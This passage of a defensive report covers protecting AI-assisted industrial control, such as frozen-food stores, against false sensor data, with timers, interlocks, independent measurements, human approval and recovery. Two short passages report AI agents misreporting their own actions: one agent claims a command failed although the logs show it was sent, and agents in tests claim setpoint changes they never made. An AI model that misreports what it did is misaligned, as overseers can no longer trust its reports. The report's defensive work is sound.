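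A related method uses a fingerprint of the surroundings, the traces of the electricity supply that audio and video recordings can pick up. The supply's frequency wanders slightly around its nominal 50 or 60 hertz, so comparing these traces with the grid's own history can help confirm when and where someone made a recording. Hatami and colleagues note that this takes 15 to 20 seconds of signal. A protection relay with a 4-millisecond cycle would complete 3,750 to 5,000 cycles in that time, so the method can't be part of its control loop. They suggest using it for slower tasks, such as authenticating an operator's command.

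### Cross-checks with other physical effects

A false temperature reading doesn't change how much heat leaks into a building. That heat is roughly proportional to the difference between the outside and inside temperatures, and the refrigeration system has to use electricity to remove it.

Suppose it is 25 °C outside the frozen-food store. At the reported −24 °C, the store would be 49 degrees colder than the outside air, but at its true −17 °C it is only 42 degrees colder. It therefore has about 14% less heat to remove than it would at the reported temperature, and its electricity use should be lower by at least that much. Deliveries and open doors also affect electricity use, so the gap may not be clear from a single day. If daily use typically varies by 10%, a nine-day average varies by only about 3%, which makes a 14% gap easier to detect.

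This cross-check is slow, but it can find a steady offset that a watermark or a noise fingerprint would miss. It requires a reasonable model of the building, which engineers have to update when someone adds insulation or replaces a compressor.

The second signal helps only if the attacker can't falsify it as well. If the thermometer and the electricity meter both report through the building-management system, an attacker who controls that system can raise the reported electricity use by 17% to match the false temperature. The electricity company's own meter would be a better choice.

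In their survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) describe a similar check for AI agents that manage computer networks. It compares three types of monitoring data and flags them if they disagree by more than a fixed amount. Bilal and colleagues treat disagreement as a reason to get further confirmation or to reduce what the agent may do on its own. They warn that passing the check doesn't prove the data true, because "correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong". The warning also applies to the two thermometers in the cold draught.

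A plant can check its agent's reports in the same way. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* gives the example of an agent that says a command failed, although the gateway's log shows that the command was sent and the receiving system recorded its arrival. Those two records are enough to establish that the agent issued the command, and the monitor reports the agent's contrary statement as a separate problem. This would help with agents like those in Joo and Kim's tests, which reported setpoint changes they had never made.

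How a safety gate uses a second measurement matters as well, as Xia's anchored check and bounded probe showed on a simulated grid.

### Manual spot checks

In the frozen-food store, a night manager with a handheld thermometer would find the 7 °C error on the first visit. The check works whether the cause is radio interference, a changed calibration constant, a compromised gateway or an old sensor, because none of these affects the handheld thermometer.

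The manager's checks can miss an attack that starts and ends between visits. If the manager checks once in each eight-hour shift, at a time the attacker can't predict, a three-hour attack within one shift has about a 38% chance of overlapping with the check. If the manager always checks at the start of the shift, an attacker who knows this can avoid the check.

Three five-minute checks a day take about 90 hours of staff time a year. Staff also need a separately calibrated thermometer, a record that a network intruder can't edit, and instructions for what to do when the thermometer and the display show different temperatures. Without those instructions, a tired employee may assume that the cheap handheld instrument is wrong and write down the number on the display.

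### The defences compared

The calculated figures in the table come from the simplified examples above. They illustrate how each method behaves but do not measure how well it performs in a plant.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses | Performance and type of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant sensors | False readings from fewer than half of the independent sensors | A shared gateway or a shared physical cause | Corrects at most one attacked sensor in three, or two in five (mathematical proof, without noise) | Sensors, wiring and calibration |
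| Out-of-band measurement | Changes made in the controller, gateway or historian | A signal that is false when it leaves the sensor | Raw signals revealed hidden faults at a working factory (accidental faults, no attack) | A recorder input and a separate network for each signal |
| Physical watermarking | Replayed readings | Steady offsets, and attackers who learn the watermark | Caught 29 of 30 replays in a simulation; a version with variable strength also ran on a laboratory motor | Larger fluctuations in the process |
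| Moving-target defence | False grid data based on old line properties | Errors that don't affect the altered lines, and attackers with fresh data | A 20% change limited the false shift to about 2.5 units (calculated) | Special devices on the lines and less efficient power flows |
| Noise fingerprinting | Invented readings and swapped devices | Replay and steady offsets | About 110 readings to notice a 20% difference in noise (calculated) | Training data, and false alarms as sensors age |
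| Cross-checks with other physical effects | Steady offsets | Two signals that the attacker can falsify together | A 7 °C error left a 14% gap in heat load, clear after about nine days (calculated) | A model of the process that engineers keep up to date |
| Manual spot checks | Lasting errors from any cause | Short attacks between visits | 38% chance of catching a three-hour attack with one check per shift (calculated) | About 90 hours of staff time a year |

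## Defences that limit what a deceived system can do

Each test described so far misses some false data, so a plant also needs limits on what a system can do when it accepts a false reading. The most useful limits don't depend on that reading. For example, a timer that restarts the compressors after a fixed number of hours works equally well whether the thermometer is right or wrong.

### How many AI systems can send commands

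In a 2026 survey of industrial organisations by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 37% said they were using or piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026). Of the AI systems in operation, 26% can write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents were unsure whether theirs could, so the share may be as high as 52%. These setups typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands.

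A marketing director from the security vendor OPSWAT co-presented the sponsored webcast that released the survey's results (SANS Institute, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security*, 2026). Krans and Idzikowski, a software development manager and a controls engineer, write in *Agentic AI in OT* (2026) that most industrial agents still only monitor equipment and notify an operator, who decides what to do. This is compatible with the SANS figures because those also cover AI systems that aren't agents.

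Few companies seem to know which AI decisions can have physical effects. In the survey behind Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped the AI decisions that could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Security vendors helped pay for the survey.

### Limits on values and rates

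Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI, recommends several checks between the AI and the controller. They reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes. Control systems already check operators' inputs against equipment limits.

A value limit keeps a command *u* between two numbers that engineers chose in advance:

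*u*_min ≤ *u* ≤ *u*_max

A rate limit gives staff time to react. If an agent may raise a cold room's setpoint by at most 0.5 °C an hour, a change from −24 to −18 °C takes 12 hours. A manager who measures the room every eight hours would notice the warming before the change was complete.

In the frozen-food store, however, the harmful command would pass every automatic check. The setpoint stays at −24 °C, and a three-hour pause is routine. A manager who had to approve the pause would also see the false reading of −24 °C. Value and rate limits stop commands that are wrong in any circumstances, but whether a pause in cooling is harmful depends on how warm the room is. To limit the pause, the plant needs information about the room that doesn't come from the suspect sensor.

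### An eight-hour limit for a cold store

Take another invented store, with better insulation. An employee has just measured its air at −24 °C with a separate thermometer. The food must stay at or below −18 °C, and engineers have established that the store warms by at most 0.75 °C an hour without cooling, even in hot weather. The longest safe pause is

(−18 − (−24)) / 0.75 = 8 hours

A timer that the agent can't change restarts the compressors at full power after eight hours. If an attacker replays a steady reading of −24 °C, the agent detects no warming and might leave the compressors off for a whole day, by which time the store could be at −6 °C. With the timer, the store gets no warmer than −18 °C.

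A short burst of cooling must not reset the timer. Otherwise the agent could pause for eight hours, cool for ten minutes and pause again. If the compressors lower the temperature by at least 1.5 °C an hour at full power, four hours are enough to make up for an eight-hour pause. They must stay at full power for that whole time regardless of the temperature reading, because a false −24 °C would otherwise make the controller switch them off early. If they have not completed the four hours, the agent needs a new independent measurement before it can pause cooling again.

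The rule doesn't interfere if the company only wants to avoid a four-hour price peak in the evening, but it can block longer pauses that would be safe. On a cool day the store might warm by only 0.4 °C an hour, and an agent with an accurate sensor could safely pause for 15 hours, nearly twice as long as the rule allows. The limit falls to 7 hours and 20 minutes if the separate thermometer may be wrong by 0.5 °C, or to four hours if it shows −21 °C. As with the voltage margins in Xia's grid tests, a more cautious limit also blocks more harmless actions.

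### Harm within the limits

An attacker can cause losses without keeping the compressors off for more than eight hours. A false price forecast could make the agent cool at the most expensive time every day. False readings could make it start and stop the compressors dozens of times a day and wear them out, unless the plant also limits the number of starts.

The timer doesn't limit cooling either. In a medicine store that has to stay between 2 and 8 °C, a false warm reading could make the controller freeze the stock, so that store would also need a limit on running time.

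The calculation assumes that the store warms by no more than 0.75 °C an hour and that restarting the compressors cools the food. The store may warm faster if someone props the door open or brings in a warm load. If an intruder stops the fans, as Claroty did in its laboratory test, the timer may restart the compressors without cooling the food.

A limit that is adequate for one site can also be inadequate when many sites are attacked at once. In a hypothetical attack on 1,000 stores, each with compressors that draw a total of 100 kilowatts, false data could make all the agents restart the compressors at the same moment. The grid would suddenly have to supply another 100 megawatts, even though every store had stayed within its own limit.

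### Interlocks and mechanical protection

An interlock is a fixed local rule that blocks an action under certain conditions. For example, a float switch can cut a compressor's power when liquid refrigerant reaches it. Some mechanical protection needs no electricity or data. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open, so a false reading on the network doesn't affect the valve.

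The attack on the Israeli food producer shows the weakness of software-only protection. The intruder could change protection thresholds over the network because the controllers stored them as numbers. Liquid carbon dioxide then destroyed the compressors. A hard-wired float switch might have saved them, and the intruder would have had to visit the plant to tamper with it. According to Help Net Security, the replacement compressors didn't match the originals, so engineers had to rework the whole system and recharge it with gas.

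Mechanical devices protect only against the extremes engineers built them to handle. For example, a relief valve can keep a refrigeration pipe from bursting, but it doesn't keep the food frozen.

### Safety instrumented systems and Triton

A safety instrumented system is a separate controller that shuts a process down when it passes a danger limit. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* lists its usual parts as sensors, logic solvers that determine whether conditions are dangerous, and final control elements, such as valves, that bring the process to a safe state. If the system has its own sensors, it can stop the process even when the ordinary controller receives a false reading. If the two share a sensor, the same false reading can cause errors in both, which is a shared-evidence failure.

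In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to alter the software in the memory of a Triconex safety controller, made by Schneider Electric, at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant shut down for several days, according to a US government advisory copied in Vulners' *Actions to Take Today to Protect Energy Sector Networks*. The advisory also warns that malware able to disable safety systems could have physical consequences. The security company FireEye believed the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident (Kaspersky ICS CERT (2017)). If so, they were probably preparing something else.

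Triton changed a safety controller's program instead of its readings, so it was not a semantic attack. But an attacker who disabled a safety system and also falsified the operators' displays would remove both the automatic shutdown and the warning that might lead someone to stop the process by hand.

The attack was easier because the plant's safety system was on the operations network, against best practice, and the controller's key switch was in the position that permits program changes, as Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports. In an early analysis, *TRISIS Malware* (2017), the security company Dragos found that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products. Dark Reading's *Triton Malware Still Targeting Energy Firms* later reported that Schneider Electric had fixed a flaw in the controller, but that older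 versions still in use remained vulnerable.

After the attack, Schneider Electric told customers to isolate safety controllers, and the computers that program them, from the rest of the plant's communications. It also told them to remove the key from a controller when nobody is changing its program. In 2022 the FBI repeated the advice on isolation and recommended one-way gateways, which let data leave the safety system but not enter it. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) blames a Russian research institute for the attack and warns that the group was still active. CISA's *TTPs of Indicted State Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors Targeting the Energy Sector* reports that the United States has indicted a member of the group.

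Evgeny Goncharov of Kaspersky said that engineers often rely on safety systems to stop cyberattacks because they confuse functional safety with cybersecurity. Designers of safety systems plan mainly for random equipment failures, but an attacker can disable the protection just before it is needed.

### A simple controller as the fallback

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the process while a simple one is ready to take over. The simple controller has so little code that engineers can test it far more thoroughly than an AI model, and can sometimes prove that it works correctly. A separate switch hands over control while the simple controller can still bring the process back to safety.

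The handover therefore has to come before the limit. Suppose the cold store's compressors need half an hour after a restart before they cool the air. The store could warm by another 0.375 °C in that time, so the simple controller has to take over after 7.5 hours instead of eight.

A proof that the program is correct does not show that the readings it receives are true. The frozen-food store's ordinary temperature controller was simple and worked correctly, but because of a false reading it still held the room at −17 °C. A switch that relies on the same reading might never hand over control to the fallback. The switch needs a timer or an independent sensor, and the fallback needs an action that is safe even if the usual reading is wrong. Full cooling is such an action for frozen food but not for vaccines. A power grid often has no such action, because disconnecting customers and leaving them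 connected can both cause harm.

### What human approval adds

Many safety plans require a person to approve an agent's more important actions. In an invented example, an operator approves 95% of the requests that look safe on the screen. If false data make every unsafe request look safe, the operator approves 95% of those too. The value of an approval as evidence depends on the ratio

P(approval | safe) / P(approval | unsafe) = 0.95 / 0.95 = 1

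A ratio of 1 means that the approval is no evidence that the action is safe. If the operator also sees an independent measurement that exposes nine out of ten unsafe requests, the ratio rises to 0.95 / 0.095 = 10, so an approval multiplies the odds that the action is safe by ten.

In the industrial deployments that Krans and Idzikowski describe, the operator reviews evidence the agent has highlighted. This can help the operator notice a pattern, but an agent misled by a false reading is likely to highlight data that support that reading.

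Before approving a long pause in cooling, an operator would need to see:

- a temperature from a separate channel, with the time of the measurement
- any recent change to the sensor's calibration, units or label
- how warm the store could get if the main reading is wrong
- how much time remains to reverse the decision

The operator also needs enough time to use this information. An operator who handles 100 requests in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, which may not be enough to phone the warehouse.

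In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), government agencies from seven countries recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses. Langner observed that workers at Natanz, for example, could have heard the centrifuges slow down. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually.

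### What governments recommend

Several of the same agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), a guide to AI agents, in May 2026. It mainly covers IT environments but is also meant for operators of critical infrastructure.

| Topic | AI in OT, December 2025 | AI agents, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | Control who can view or change OT data, and protect the data from poisoning | Consider how far to trust each source, validate inputs, and check that messages are intact and recent |
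| Human oversight | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved; don't use language models for safety decisions | Use agents only for low-risk tasks, and require human approval before high-impact actions |
| Fallback | Return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to do so | Stop and ask a person when uncertain, and be able to restore an earlier version of the agent |
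| Independent evidence | Suggests alternative sensors | Suggests confirming critical outputs against multiple sources |
| Legal force | Voluntary | General advice |

Neither document requires a measurement from a channel that the attacker doesn't control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend independent monitoring systems, but these compare an agent's reports with system logs, not with the physical process. They also suggest redundant agents that check each other's outputs, which can catch one agent's mistake, but two agents that read the same historian would both receive its false data.

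The advice to stop when uncertain can also be risky in a physical process, because an agent that stops while the compressors are off leaves them off. The plant has to define a safe state for the equipment as well as for the agent, for example by making the compressors restart whenever they lose contact with the agent.

Following the recommendation to use agents only for low-risk tasks would prevent much of the harm described here, since few people would consider vaccine storage low-risk. But the recommendation is not legally binding, and the SANS survey shows that some companies already let AI systems write to control systems.

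### Running without the AI

A plant can switch off an agent fairly easily if its ordinary controllers still work and staff know how to use them. Running the plant is much harder if SCADA is also suspect. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes another SANS survey, in which only 15% of 696 practitioners said their critical processes could run safely for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central control. Another 34% said they were partially capable of this, and 40% didn't know.

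A smaller group of security chiefs was more confident. If attackers compromised their companies' IT, 62% expected to manage temporarily with manual controls, and the other 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated OT systems. None expected production to slow down or stop. But only 58% of their exercises required plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to run the plant by hand, to take part.

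SANS recommends a test at least once a year with those operators, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). Among organisations that test every year and fully include OT in their recovery plans, 46% expected to restart their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are the organisations' own estimates, and better-prepared companies may also be more likely to run tests, so the difference doesn't prove that testing speeds up recovery.

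### Finding out which data to trust

After a semantic attack, switching to manual control or restoring the agent's software doesn't correct a false reading. Staff must first bring the process to a state that is safe without relying on the suspect data, such as full cooling in a frozen-food store. They can then check each important sensor against an instrument the attacker couldn't reach, and check calibration constants, units and labels against an offline copy from before the attack.

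In an earlier survey by the SANS Institute, nearly one in five incidents took more than a month to remediate. SANS attributes much of the delay to staff having to check the state of devices and the physical process before they restart a plant.

A recent backup may also contain false data. In the earlier slow-poisoning example, the reading was wrong by 7 °C after 140 days. A backup of the detector made 30 days earlier would already treat about 5 °C of that error as normal. Staff need to find the last independent measurement that agreed with the records, restore a version of the detector from before the readings began to drift, and retrain it on data they have checked.

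Restoring the agent's authority should be the last step in recovering from an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving a new agent more autonomy in stages, and the same approach makes sense here. The agent can start by making recommendations, which staff compare with independent measurements before letting it send commands again.
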